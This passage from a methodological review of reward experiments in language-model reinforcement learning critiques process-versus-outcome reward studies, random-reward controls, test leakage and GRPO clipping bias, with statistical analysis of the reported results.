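If an experiment tests five new rewards, none of them works, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is $1 - 0.95^5$, or 23%. The Bonferroni correction, which Colas and colleagues recommend, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With five comparisons the threshold becomes 1%, and detecting a five-point effect takes 24 runs per arm instead of 16. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. It gives the same protection against false alarms as Bonferroni and never detects fewer effects.

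The number of comparisons has to include every benchmark, checkpoint and variant that the researcher would have accepted as evidence for the claim. Reveron-Fonseca also counted a planned comparison that was never run. Selecting the best seeds causes the same problem less visibly, and Henderson and colleagues note that averaging only the top runs was not uncommon. If scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of five runs that differ only in seed beats their true mean by 5.8 points on average. Comparing that best run with the baseline's mean would therefore show a sizable gain even if the reward had no effect.

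### Resampling seeds and problems together

A confidence interval describes only the variation included in its calculation. Cao and colleagues calculated their interval for pass@1 by resampling problems, so it applies only to two particular models. Reveron-Fonseca calculated an interval for the gap between agents by resampling only seeds, so it applies to new runs on the same test. A claim that a reward improves mathematical reasoning is about new runs and new problems, so its interval needs to include variation from both.

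One way to build such an interval starts with a grid that has a row for each pair of seeds, a column for each problem, and the difference between the two arms in each cell. A program then draws rows and columns with replacement, averages the resulting grid, and repeats this several thousand times. The interval spans the middle 95% of these averages. Drawing whole rows and columns accounts for the way one run affects all its answers and one hard problem affects all the runs.

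A claim about new test items can require many more training runs than a claim about the items tested. Reveron-Fonseca calculates that an interval of ±5 points around the gap between agents takes 21 seeds for a claim about the 64 test maps, but 178 for a claim about new maps. Adding maps would be a better use of the effort than adding seeds. The same applies to short mathematics tests. If the effect of a reward varies between problems with a standard deviation of 20 points, a 30-problem test leaves a standard error of 3.7 points however many models the researcher trains, compared with 0.9 points for a 500-problem test.

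Resampling can't make up for having too few runs. With three seeds, one resample in nine contains the same seed three times, and the resulting interval is too narrow. Colas and colleagues and Jordan and colleagues both warn of this problem in small samples. With so few seeds, reporting every paired difference is more informative.

### Fixing the plan in advance

All these calculations assume that the analysis plan does not depend on the results. A researcher who adds seeds until the difference becomes significant breaks that assumption. Testing at the 5% level after each fifth of the planned runs raises the chance of a false alarm to about 14%. *Preregistration* prevents this by recording the plan before there are any results. For a comparison of rewards, the plan should name the main outcome, the budget at which to measure it, the seeds, the margin for equivalence, the correction for multiple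 comparisons and the treatment of crashed or collapsed runs, since dropping one bad run from a small arm can shift its average by several points.

Reveron-Fonseca wrote such a plan for each stage and stored a digital fingerprint of it so that later changes would be detectable. For the final comparison, 64 new maps stayed sealed until the analysis code was complete, and the software blocked opening them a second time for a different analysis. The plan was not on a public registry, so readers have to trust the released records. Reveron-Fonseca added arms after looking at partial results, but labeled them exploratory and gave them no verdict.

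Kirouane and Petrocheilos preregistered targets for a later stage of reinforcement learning, including one for how often the model would reason in English when told to. Compliance rose by 9.1 points. They could have presented this gain as a success, but they reported that it fell short of the preregistered target.

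## Experiments that swap the reward for an equal number of updates

The usual experiment on a training signal compares arms that receive the same number of updates and differ only in the function that computes the reward. This design is popular partly because it is easy to implement. In most training software, the reward is one function that a researcher can replace without changing the rest of the program.

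In these experiments, the budget $b$ in $\Delta(b)$ is the number of updates. They test whether the model is more accurate after $N$ updates with the new reward than after $N$ updates with the reference reward. An update counts the same whether its reward came from string matching or from thousands of tokens generated by a second model, so the result reflects the quality of the signal but not the compute needed to produce it. This interpretation holds only if the swap changes nothing else, and published experiments vary widely in how well they meet this condition.

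### The first comparison of process and outcome feedback

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter language model. They measured two error rates. The final-answer error is the share of the 1,319 test problems that the model gets wrong. The trace error is the share of solutions with a correct answer but at least one wrong step, which human raters estimated from 200 problems per model. In one such solution, the model correctly multiplies 6 face masks a day by 2 to get 12, but its stated reason is that "there are 2 days in a day".

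Their training method was expert iteration. In each round the policy generates candidate solutions, a selection rule picks the ones to keep, and the policy trains on those as if a person had written them. The reward acts through the selection rule. Uesato and colleagues tried three rules on a policy that they had already fine-tuned on GSM8K's worked solutions:

- A final-answer check keeps one random correct solution out of 96.
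- An outcome-supervised reward model (ORM) keeps the highest-scoring solution out of 96. The ORM learned to predict, after every step, whether the solution would end in the right answer.
- A PRM picks the best of 96 candidates for the first step, then the best of 96 for the next, until the solution is complete. It learned from human labels whether the steps so far are correct.

The two reward-model arms had nearly the same error rates. The ORM arm had a final-answer error of 12.7% and a trace error of 3.4%, and the PRM arm had 12.9% and 3.8%. The final-answer gap is about three test problems, and the trace gap is less than one solution in 200. How rater disagreements are counted changes the trace error far more than the choice of reward model does. If both raters must mark an error for it to count, the trace error is 0.0% for the ORM arm and 0.5% for the PRM arm; if one rater is enough, it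 is 6.8% and 7.1%.

This tie is weak evidence that process and outcome feedback are equally good, because the two arms differed in much more than the kind of feedback:

- The ORM trained on 96 solutions to each of 7,118 problems, about 680,000 in all, which a program labeled by their final answers. The PRM's human labels covered 1,560 solutions to 530 problems.
- The human labels came only from problems on which the fine-tuned policy's most common answer was wrong.
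- The PRM started from the ORM's weights, so it had already learned from the outcome labels. It also trained at a learning rate 20 times lower.
- The ORM selected whole solutions and the PRM selected single steps.
- At test time each policy generated 96 solutions, and a reward model weighted their votes on the answer. Each arm used its own reward model, so the test measured the reward models as well as the policies.
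- Training ran for five rounds, and each arm kept the round with the lowest error on the test set, so the arms need not have made equally many updates.

Uesato and colleagues also tested the policies without a reward model, which changes the comparison. The table gives final-answer errors in percent.

| Selection rule in training | One greedy answer | Majority vote of 96 | Vote weighted by a reward model |
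|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 41.1 | 22.3 | 14.1 |
| Final-answer check | 35.0 | 20.2 | 14.2 |
| ORM | 31.2 | 17.8 | 12.7 |
| PRM | 34.4 | 17.6 | 12.9 |

When each policy gives one answer by always choosing its most likely next token, the ORM arm scores 3.2 points higher than the PRM arm. The standard error of that gap is about 1.8 points even before counting variation between training runs, so the gap may be due to chance. The PRM arm scores only 0.6 points higher than the plain answer-check arm.

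The two reward models may have performed alike because they had learned much the same thing. On individual steps, the ORM's predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a bad step is easier for the model than working out the answer internally. If they are right, the experiment compared two noisy versions of the same signal. They caution that this may not hold in domains other than mathematics, because a bad step there is less likely to make the result wrong.

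Another pair of arms in the same paper comes closer to changing only the training signal. Both began from the base model with five worked examples in its prompt, and both used an ORM at test time. Using the ORM instead of the answer check to select training solutions lowered the final-answer error from 16.6% to 13.8% and the trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%. Human step labels cannot explain the improvement, since neither arm used any. However, the amount of training data also changed, because the answer check kept every correct solution while the ORM kept only the best one. The trace-error ranges between strict and lenient rating, 2.1–22.8% and 2.6–8.4%, also overlap.

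### Varying the weight of the process reward

Palandye and colleagues held more fixed. All five of their arms trained Qwen2.5-0.5B for 580 updates, or five passes through 7,473 problems, with 64 prompts per batch, five solutions per prompt and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. The reward was

$$R = \lambda R_{\text{process}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{outcome}}$$

where $R_{\text{process}}$ is their reward for steps that match the reference solution and $R_{\text{outcome}}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. The last column below comes from a straight line fitted to the five reported accuracies.

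| Process weight λ | Reported accuracy | Straight-line fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (outcome only) | 53.75% | 51.1% |
| 0.1 | 49.30% | 52.3% |
| 0.5 | 57.40% | 57.1% |
| 0.9 | 61.10% | 61.8% |
| 1 (process only) | 63.73% | 63.0% |

Palandye and colleagues ran each arm once and call the differences indicative. The 10-point gap between the pure rewards is about five times its test-set error of 1.9 points, but variation between runs is a larger concern. If the standard deviation between runs were 5 points, as in Verma's setup, the gap between two single runs would have a standard error of 7.1 points, and a 10-point gap could be chance. Chance could not explain the gap if the spread were 0.6 points, as in Cao and colleagues' GRPO runs.

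The three mixed arms make it possible to estimate roughly how much single runs vary. If accuracy rises linearly with λ, the scatter around the fitted line reflects that variation, and it is about 2.4 points. The line rises by 11.8 points from outcome-only to process-only, with a 95% interval of 3.4 to 20.2. Chance is enough to explain why the arm at λ = 0.1 scored below the pure outcome reward, which Palandye and colleagues single out as a sign that the two rewards conflict. The two arms lie only about 3 points from the line, in opposite directions.

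All of this assumes that the accuracy column measures the same thing in every row, which the process-only figure of 63.73% puts in doubt. No whole number of correct answers out of 1,319 gives that percentage (840 gives 63.68% and 841 gives 63.76%), whereas the outcome-only figure corresponds to 709 correct answers. Palandye and colleagues took the scores from a training-log field whose name refers to the reward. If that field recorded each arm's own reward, the process-only figure would be an average of partial credits, and the mixed arms could fall between the two extremes even if all five models solved equally many problems. A copying error would also explain the mismatch. Running the same answer checker on all five saved models would show how many problems each one solves.

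On a sample of 45 test problems, 64% of the steps in process-only solutions matched the reference, compared with 77% in outcome-only solutions, even though only the process-only arm was trained purely to produce such matches. Only 22% of process-only solutions were logically valid, compared with 40% of outcome-only solutions. The paper's abstract nevertheless credits process-only training with higher step validity. The arm at λ = 0.9 did better than both, with 84% of steps matching and 60% of solutions valid, but 45 problems and one run per arm are too few to establish why.

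Even a confirmed 10-point gain could come from the worked solutions, which only the process reward uses in full. A fairer comparison would also train the outcome-reward model on these solutions, for instance by fine-tuning on them before applying the reward. In Uesato and colleagues' experiments, that extra stage lowered the error with greedy decoding after final-answer training only from 36.4% to 35.0%, but their model was 140 times larger and may have had less to learn from such solutions. The untrained baseline, which answered without written reasoning, doesn't affect the gaps between the trained arms.

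*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* varies the process weight in a more controlled setting. Its policy has 107 million parameters and learned from scratch on synthetic stories about people who own, lend and break objects. Starting from one checkpoint, the experiment covers six weights from 0 to 1 on two selections of training problems, with one run for each of the twelve combinations and about 220,000 tasks per run. The reward is

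$$R = \begin{cases} \lambda P + (1-\lambda) A & \text{if } A = 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } A = 0 \end{cases}$$

where $A$ is 1 for a right answer and $P$ is 1 if the whole written trace matches the reference. With λ = 0.8, a right answer with a matching trace earns 1, a right answer with any flaw in the trace earns 0.2, and a wrong answer earns nothing.

The results differ by type of task. On deductive tasks, which ask for the state of an object after a series of events, the gain in pass@1 peaked at λ = 0.8. On abductive tasks, which ask for a missing event, training on either selection of problems with only the outcome reward made the model worse, and a process weight of 0.2 was enough to prevent the decline. Gains on the other two types, inferring a kinship rule and completing an analogy, fluctuated but stayed positive. The paper plots these gains but does not list their values. The model trained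 on one of the selections at λ = 0.8 solved 55.9% of deductive and 23.5% of abductive tasks.

The scoring rule favors the process reward. A solution counts as correct only if its answer is right and its trace matches the reference, which is also what the process reward requires at λ = 1. At λ = 0, the model gets no reward for keeping to the reference format, so its score can fall because its traces drift, even if it finds as many missing events as before. Scoring answers and traces separately would distinguish this from a decline in finding events. The paper also warns against treating gaps of a few points as reliable orderings, since its confidence intervals account only for variation from the choice of test items. Its results support this caution, because deductive performance on one selection of problems dropped sharply when the number of solutions per prompt changed to eight, with the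 reward held constant.

### Process scores that separate tied solutions

When the solutions to a prompt are all right or all wrong, the outcome reward leaves them tied, but a process score can still rank them. A process reward may therefore help by making more prompts usable, even if it doesn't credit individual steps more precisely.

This may have happened in an experiment in *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) on agents that analyze data by writing and running code. The paper's reward model, DataPRM, can run its own code to check a step. It gives a step 1 if it is correct, 0.5 if it is a correctable error, such as guessing a column name that the file doesn't contain, and 0 if it is a mistake that the agent cannot recover from. The 0.5 score matters because Qiu and colleagues found that general-purpose PRMs gave low scores to such guesses even when the agent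 went on to solve the task.

They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with GRPO, sampling four solutions per task. Half of the reward was the outcome and half was the average step score. Suppose all four solutions to a task reach the right answer, but one of them first tries a wrong column name. If its four steps score 1, 0.5, 1 and 1, its reward is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.875 ≈ 0.94, while a flawless solution gets 1. The policy therefore learns to avoid the wrong column name, whereas with the outcome reward alone all four solutions would tie and the task would have no effect on training.

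Such ties are common with small groups. A policy that solves a task 78% of the time would get four solutions all right or all wrong in 37% of groups, by the formula for uniform groups. The process-trained model solved 78.73% of tasks on DABench, a data-analysis test, and 64.84% on TableBench, which asks questions about tables. Qiu and colleagues report that it outperformed the outcome-only model on both, but they give the latter's scores only in a chart and do not state how many seeds they ran.

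They attribute the advantage to exploration. After 200 training steps, the entropy of the outcome-only policy, a measure of how varied its choices are, had fallen to about 0.12 and its reward had stopped rising. The policy trained with step scores kept an entropy of about 0.18, and its reward continued to rise. The share of tasks it solved at least once in three attempts also grew, while the outcome-only policy's share did not. However, the two reward curves are not comparable, because only one includes partial credit for steps. The difference in entropy also doesn't show that finer rewards caused the better results. GRPO still gives every token of a solution the same credit in this experiment, since the step scores enter as an average.

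The process arm also had access to knowledge from a stronger model, because DataPRM learned from more than 7,000 examples with step scores from DeepSeek-V3.2, which is far larger than the policy. Any difference between the arms therefore has at least three possible causes: this added knowledge, fewer tied groups and the preference for clean intermediate steps. An outcome-only arm that replaces tied groups with fresh prompts would test the effect of having fewer ties. Random step scores, one of the control rewards in the next section, would break the same ties without adding knowledge.

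### Process rewards that lost

Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PRPO*, compared five rewards on two Qwen2.5-Math models, using the same PRM in four of them. One arm added the average PRM score to the outcome reward. Another, PURE, based credit on the lowest-scoring part of the solution. Their proposed method, PRPO, cuts a solution into segments at points where the policy is uncertain about the next token. It gives each segment a standardized PRM score and adds the solution's outcome reward minus the group mean. Two arms used PRPO, one on top of the outcome reward and the other on top of the averaged reward. The table gives accuracy in percent on 500 MATH problems. Its last column averages pass@k on AIME 2024 over five values of $k$, the number of attempts, from 8 to 128.

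| Reward | 1.5B model, MATH | 7B model, MATH | 7B model, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only (GRPO) | 61.2 | 69.8 | 53.3 |
| Outcome plus average PRM score | 64.0 | 71.0 | 38.0 |
| PURE | 64.2 | 71.4 | 57.3 |
| PRPO on the outcome reward | 64.4 | 72.0 | 56.7 |
| PRPO on the averaged reward | 66.0 | 70.6 | 58.7 |

All the PRM rewards beat the outcome reward on MATH, but by small margins. The largest lead, 4.8 points, has a standard error of about 3 points if we treat the test samples as independent and ignore variation between seeds. Testing all the arms on the same problems probably reduces that error somewhat. The arms also used early stopping, so they may not have made exactly the same number of updates.

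On AIME 2024, the model trained on the averaged reward solved 3 to 8 fewer of the 30 problems than the outcome-only model at every value of $k$. Some of this gap may be sampling noise. On AIME 2025, the outcome-only model's pass@k fell from 37.9% at 32 attempts to 27.6% at 64, then rose to 41.4% at 128. More attempts cannot lower a model's true pass@k, so the drop of about three problems must come from sampling. The deficit on AIME 2024 is harder to attribute to sampling because it is consistent, but it may still come from one unlucky training run.

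Training on process scores alone made the 7B model's answers shorter and eventually turned them into meaningless strings. Ding and colleagues hypothesize that this happened because of how token credits add up. For example, if the first 20 tokens of a solution have an advantage of −0.1 each and a good step after them has +1, the credits sum to −1. The update can then make the opening less likely, so the policy reaches the good step less often. One collapsed run cannot confirm this hypothesis.

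Their ablation on the smaller model shows that the result depends strongly on how PRM scores are converted into token credits. Before training, the model scored 49.8% on MATH with four worked examples in its prompt. After PRPO training, it scored 64.4% with the cuts at uncertain tokens, 29.8% with cuts at regular intervals, and 2.4% with random cuts. The same PRM thus improved the model in one arm and severely damaged it in the other two, so a poor result in a reward swap may reflect the conversion rule more than the PRM.

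A dense reward might also help at first and do harm later. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, trained agents on WebShop, a simulated online store in which the agent searches for a product that fits a description. Their reward model scores each action, and it learned to make the scores in an attempt add up to that attempt's final reward. They warn that dense rewards of this kind speed up learning but can lower the final success rate if the scores don't fully agree with the true outcome. A comparison at equal updates could then favor the dense reward early in training and the outcome reward later, so measuring at only one point would miss the reversal.

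Liu and colleagues therefore use the dense reward only to find useful attempts. They train a copy of the policy on the dense reward, let it act, and relabel its attempts with the true outcome. The main policy learns only from outcome rewards, and these attempts make up an eighth of each batch. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the starting model, the success rate was 5.5 points higher than with ordinary GRPO on WebShop and 5.7 points higher on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks.

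In the Connect Four experiment by Luan and colleagues, a rule-based dense reward also lowered the win rate. Singh and colleagues found that, at equal updates, a Monte-Carlo reward led by 1.5 points in one training recipe but trailed by 12.4 points in another, where the reward had a high weight. The weight and the conversion rule can each change whether a reward helps or hurts, and the stopping point may too, so a single swap tests only one version of a reward at one stopping point.

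### From equal updates to a choice of reward

With enough seeds and a common test, an equal-update experiment can show that a reward improves learning per update for a given starting model and settings. It can't determine which reward gives better results for the same money, but its negative results help answer that question more than its positive ones. Suppose a process reward costs more per update and doesn't beat the outcome reward after $N$ updates. The same money would pay for more than $N$ updates with the outcome reward. The process reward could then do better at equal cost only if the extra updates made the model trained on the outcome reward worse.

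A method that wins after an equal number of updates may not win after equal training time, because its updates may take longer. Ding and colleagues measured 46.8 seconds per update for GRPO and 80.8 seconds with the PRM. One pass through their 12,000 training problems, in batches of 128, takes about 94 updates. GRPO could make about 162 updates in the time the PRM arm takes to make 94. Whether the extra 68 would close the 3.2-point gap between GRPO and PRPO on the smaller model depends on how quickly GRPO is still improving by then. An experimenter can find out by running the faster arm past $N$ updates and recording its accuracy along the way.

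Counting only the main policy's updates can understate the work a method does. Liu and colleagues match their baseline's batch size by using 14 fresh attempts and 2 stored ones in place of 16 fresh ones. But every block of $k$ updates to the main policy also requires $k$ updates to the copy that explores with the dense reward, plus the attempts that the copy generates.

Some costs arise before training begins. Uesato and colleagues needed people to check solutions step by step, and Qiu and colleagues needed two large models to generate and label the examples for DataPRM. A reward model can be reused across many training runs, so the cost per run depends on how often a laboratory uses it. A two-point gain per run may be worth the expense for a group that will train fifty models but not for a group that will train one.

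## Experiments with uninformative rewards as controls

The reward swaps in the previous section compared rewards that all carried some information about the solutions. Researchers can also compare the real reward with a *control reward* designed to lack one of its properties, such as its link to correctness. If a policy improves almost as much under the control, the missing property explains little of the gain.

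### Why the untrained model is not enough

Many papers measure a reward's effect by how much the trained model outperforms the starting model. Part of that gain can come from changes that almost any training would cause.

A model's score can rise because the model adapts to the format of the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with extra mathematical pre-training, did much worse on MATH-500 with its official chat template (the fixed text that surrounds each problem) than without it. Much of the model's apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the accuracy it had without the template before that training. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, raised the same model's accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without further training by making every answer begin with a sentence proposing to use Python.

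A policy can gain just by finishing within the length limit, as in Singh and colleagues' setup, or by becoming more confident. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly in 60% of samples. If training makes it always give its most common answer, its pass@1 rises to 100%, although it could already solve the problem. If the most common answer is wrong, the same change lowers pass@1 to zero.

A comparison with the starting model counts all of these changes as effects of the reward. It also depends on an accurate score for the starting model, and some of these papers understate that score, as a later section explains.

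### Six controls and what each removes

| Control | What the policy receives | What the control removes |
|---|---|---|
| No update | Nothing; the weights stay fixed | Every effect of training |
| Random reward | 1 or 0 by chance, whatever the solution | Any link between the reward and the text |
| Format-only reward | 1 if the solution contains a boxed answer | Any check of what the answer is |
| Majority-answer reward | 1 if the answer matches the model's own most common answer | Outside knowledge of the right answer |
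| Shuffled reward | The real step credits, in random order within the solution | The link between credit and particular steps |
| Another run's rewards | The rewards that a different run earned | The link between the rewards and this run's solutions |

The first four rows order the outcome rewards so that each adds one effect to the previous one. Random reward shows what the optimizer does to the model without guidance. Format-only reward adds the benefit of presenting an answer properly, and majority-answer reward adds the benefit of greater confidence. Only the real reward's gain over the majority-answer reward reflects access to the right answers.

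Replacing the real reward with a coin flip removes its information, but can also increase the number of prompts that affect training. If a policy solves a problem 90% of the time, all 16 solutions in a group will be correct in 19% of cases, and the real reward then has no effect because the solutions tie. Coin flips almost never tie across 16 solutions. An experimenter can avoid this mismatch by shuffling the real rewards among the solutions in each group, which keeps the number of ties the same.

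The shuffled reward in the table is a control for dense rewards. In the baker example, the Monte-Carlo credits for the three steps were +0.25, +0.25 and −0.75. A shuffle might assign the −0.75 to the correct multiplication, but the credits would still sum to −0.25. If the policy learned equally well from the shuffled credits, the placement of the credits would not explain the benefit of the dense reward. Singh and colleagues include a shuffled-reward arm in their matched-compute experiments.

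### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, using 16 solutions per prompt and several rewards. The table gives the percentage-point gain on MATH-500 over the starting accuracy of 49.4%.

| Reward for | After 150 updates | After 300 updates |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | +28.8 | +29.1 |
| The starting model's majority answer | +27.0 | +27.1 |
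| A particular wrong answer | +24.2 | +24.1 |
| Nothing (random, probability 0.5) | +15.6 | +21.4 |
| Any boxed answer | +22.0 | +13.8 |

After 300 updates, random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Rewarding correct answers gained only 2.0 points more than rewarding majority answers, a difference within the error of a 500-problem test. The ranking of the format-only and random rewards also depended on when training stopped. Format-only rewards were 6.4 points ahead after 150 updates and 7.6 points behind after 300.

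The wrong-answer arm's result is less surprising than it looks. Shao and colleagues built this arm by keeping only the training problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong, then rewarding solutions that matched that answer. The arm therefore differs from the others in its prompts as well as its reward. They suggest that many of the wrong answers are close to the right ones, so the reward still favors mostly sound reasoning. They also suggest that a solution can match only if it states a readable answer.

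On the 2024 AIME problems, the wrong-answer and random arms each gained 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On the 2025 problems, written after the models' training cutoff, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and scores in the other arms changed by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

The pattern did not carry over to other model families when Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight more models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly under every reward except the random one. Two versions of OLMo2-7B stayed roughly flat under random, format-only and wrong-answer rewards and improved substantially only with correct ones. Llama models mostly stayed flat or got worse under the uninformative rewards. A 20-point gain over the starting model is thus weak evidence for a new reward on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, because random rewards can produce one too. In its ICML 2026 summary,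 *Spurious Rewards* recommends using such rewards as diagnostic controls, along with tests on several model families.

### Habits, leaked problems and familiar tasks

Shao and colleagues base their own explanation on Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code in its solutions. Before training, the model did this in 65% of its MATH-500 solutions, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. It was right in 60.9% of the solutions with code and 28.0% of those without. Training with random rewards raised the share of solutions with code to as much as 95.6%.

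More frequent code alone can't explain the whole gain. If the model had used code on every problem and stayed at 60.9% accuracy, it would have gained 11.5 points, about half of what the random arm gained. Making answers begin with Python gives a more direct estimate, 15.0 points. The same opening lowered accuracy by 28.6 points for Llama3.2-3B-Instruct and 19.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B, so writing code helps only models that do it well.

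Shao and colleagues also tried to block the habit by withholding the reward from any solution that contained the word "python". The format-only reward then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as their explanation predicts. But the wrong-answer reward helped as much as before on MATH-500 and somewhat less on harder tests. They conclude that training must bring out other useful habits, such as less repetition.

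Wu, Zhang and colleagues instead blame leaked test problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases. It also gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. The corresponding figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer test from May 2025, Qwen's completion rate fell to zero, which suggests that its pre-training data included many of the MATH-500 problems.

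To avoid leakage, the rewards were tested on randomly generated arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps, with 700 for training and 300 for validation in each set. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding only incorrect answers made performance collapse.

The arithmetic test differs from MATH-500 in more than leakage, however. Its correct reward was a graded score for closeness to the answer, because exact matches were too rare to train on. That score carried more information than the right-or-wrong reward on MATH-500. The model's next-token predictions were also much less certain on 10-step arithmetic. Wu, Zhang and colleagues argue that random rewards mainly strengthen tokens that are already very likely, and a model could lack such tokens on a new task for reasons other than the absence of leakage.

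*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorization inside the network and identifies layers that seem to switch Qwen from reasoning to recall. It treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward. But a question also meets that rule if the model learned to write code or box its answers, so the rule assumes the leakage that the study would need to show.

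Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, argue that leakage is not necessary and that random rewards can help wherever the model is already capable. They measure this capability, which they call model-task alignment, by whether at least one of several sampled answers is correct. Their best evidence comes from Operation, a set of reasoning problems that neither of their models could complete from partial text. After training on other logic puzzles, the models had these accuracies on Operation, in percent:

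| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 27.2 | 60.4 |
| Random | 53.6 | 69.2 |
| Format only | 37.2 | 68.8 |
| Correct answer | 82.4 | 76.0 |

For Llama, random reward did no better than format-only reward, so Llama's 8.8-point gain may come from learning to format its answers. Formatting is a harder explanation to support for Qwen's 26.4-point gain, because format-only reward raised Qwen's score by only 10.0 points. The result is evidence against leakage being the only cause.

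Alignment predicts where gains occur better than it explains how they arise, and its predictions are sometimes wrong. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 1.5% to 10.2% on SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles, but lowered it from 45.2% to 32.7% on BBH, a collection of multi-step reasoning tasks.

### A bias in the algorithm

None of these explanations accounts for why random rewards push the model in any particular direction. For a solution $y$ with a reward $r$ that does not depend on it, the average update of a plain policy-gradient method such as REINFORCE is proportional to

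$$\mathbb{E}[r\,\nabla \log \pi(y)] = \mathbb{E}[r]\sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y) = \mathbb{E}[r]\,\nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = 0$$

The last step holds because probabilities always add up to 1. Individual runs can still drift, but across many seeds the changes should not favor the behaviors the model already tends to produce.

GRPO departs from this calculation when it makes several updates with the same batch of solutions. It divides each token's current probability by its probability when the policy wrote the solution. GRPO stops using a positive advantage to raise the token's probability once this ratio is above $1+\epsilon$, and stops using a negative advantage to lower it once the ratio is below $1-\epsilon$. This is called *clipping*, and Shao and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.2 in their experiments.

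Under random rewards, the upward and downward pushes on a token's probability cancel on average while the ratio of its new probability to its old one stays between 0.8 and 1.2. Above 1.2 only the downward push remains, and below 0.8 only the upward push does. A token that starts at a probability of 0.85 would have to exceed 1.02 to be pushed down on average, which is impossible, but it is pushed up if it drops below 0.68. A token that starts at 0.02 is pushed down once it passes 0.024. This asymmetry favors what the model already tends to write.

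Shao and colleagues tested the account by removing clipping in three ways, and the random reward no longer gave a reliable gain. Two of the methods adjusted the batch sizes so that GRPO made one update per batch, which also cut the number of updates to an eighth. The third deleted the clipping term from the code and kept the number of updates the same, but its results varied widely between seeds and some runs still reached high accuracy. The ablation therefore supports the account but does not settle it.

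The size of the effect should also depend on the learning rate. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives that clipping does not change the main direction of GRPO's updates when the steps are small compared with the clipping limits. With such steps, few tokens reach the limits. Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that clipping under random rewards makes the policy more confident, but that this alone is not enough to improve accuracy. They also argue that random rewards can help even without leaked problems.

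In a research note, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues replaced the language model with a two-armed bandit, a problem in which the policy repeatedly chooses between two options. Both options gave the same average reward, so the rewards favored neither. Training with REINFORCE didn't systematically shift the policy toward either option, but training with GRPO shifted it toward whichever option it had chosen more often at the start. Leaked problems and coding habits can't explain this shift, because the bandit doesn't involve any problems to leak or code to write.

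Oertell and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH with four algorithms. Accuracy stayed flat under random rewards and rose under correct ones with RLoo, a version of REINFORCE that compares each solution with the others in its group, and with REBEL, which fits the policy by regression. PPO and GRPO, which both use clipping, changed accuracy considerably under random rewards. GRPO raised it with one seed and lowered it with another, so the direction of the change in one random-reward run does not reliably predict the direction in the next.

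The explanations are more compatible than the disagreements between their proponents suggest. The algorithm can push the model toward behavior that is already likely, and the model's existing tendencies and memorized content determine whether that behavior scores higher. A random-reward result from another paper is therefore a poor control if that paper used a different model, algorithm or learning rate.

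### Dividing a gain into null, elicitation and reward design

With four of the controls, an experimenter can divide the total gain into parts. Gao (2026), in *What Does “True Minus Random” Estimate?*, calls the final accuracies $a_F$ with no update (frozen), $a_R$ with random reward, $a_S$ with majority-answer reward and $a_T$ with the true reward, and writes

$$a_T - a_F = \underbrace{(a_R - a_F)}_{\text{null}} + \underbrace{(a_S - a_R)}_{\text{elicitation}} + \underbrace{(a_T - a_S)}_{\text{reward design}}$$

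The difference between the true arm and the random arm equals elicitation plus reward design, where elicitation is the gain from strengthening the model's own most common answers. Some researchers call this whole difference the effect of the reward, and so credit the verifier with gains that the model's own votes could have produced.

Gao computed the terms in a simulator where a single number, the *prior strength*, sets the probability that the model's most common answer is right. The table gives the results in percentage points.

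| | Prior strength 0.20 | Prior strength 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting accuracy | 16.9% | 76.2% |
| Null | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Elicitation | −7.6 | +11.6 |
| Reward design | +26.9 | +0.7 |
| True minus random | +19.3 | +12.2 |
| Reward design as a share of true minus random | 139% | 5% |

At a prior strength of 0.20, the most common answer is usually wrong, so strengthening it does harm that the true reward avoids. At 0.80, the model's own votes are nearly as good as a verifier. An experimenter who reported only the difference between the true and random rewards would find effects of similar size at both strengths and miss that they arise in almost opposite ways.

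The identity holds for any four numbers, because $a_R$ and $a_S$ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, but the terms don't necessarily measure separate causes. Moving from the majority-answer reward to the true one replaces the whole reward rather than adding a verifier to it, and a different set of intermediate controls would divide the same total differently. The terms also can't be read as parts of a whole, since one has a share of 139%. Gao tested whether the benefit of the true reward stays the same at different prior strengths, with a threshold of 3 points fixed in advance. The benefit varied, with an interaction of 8.9 points, so a reward-design term from one model can't simply be applied to another.

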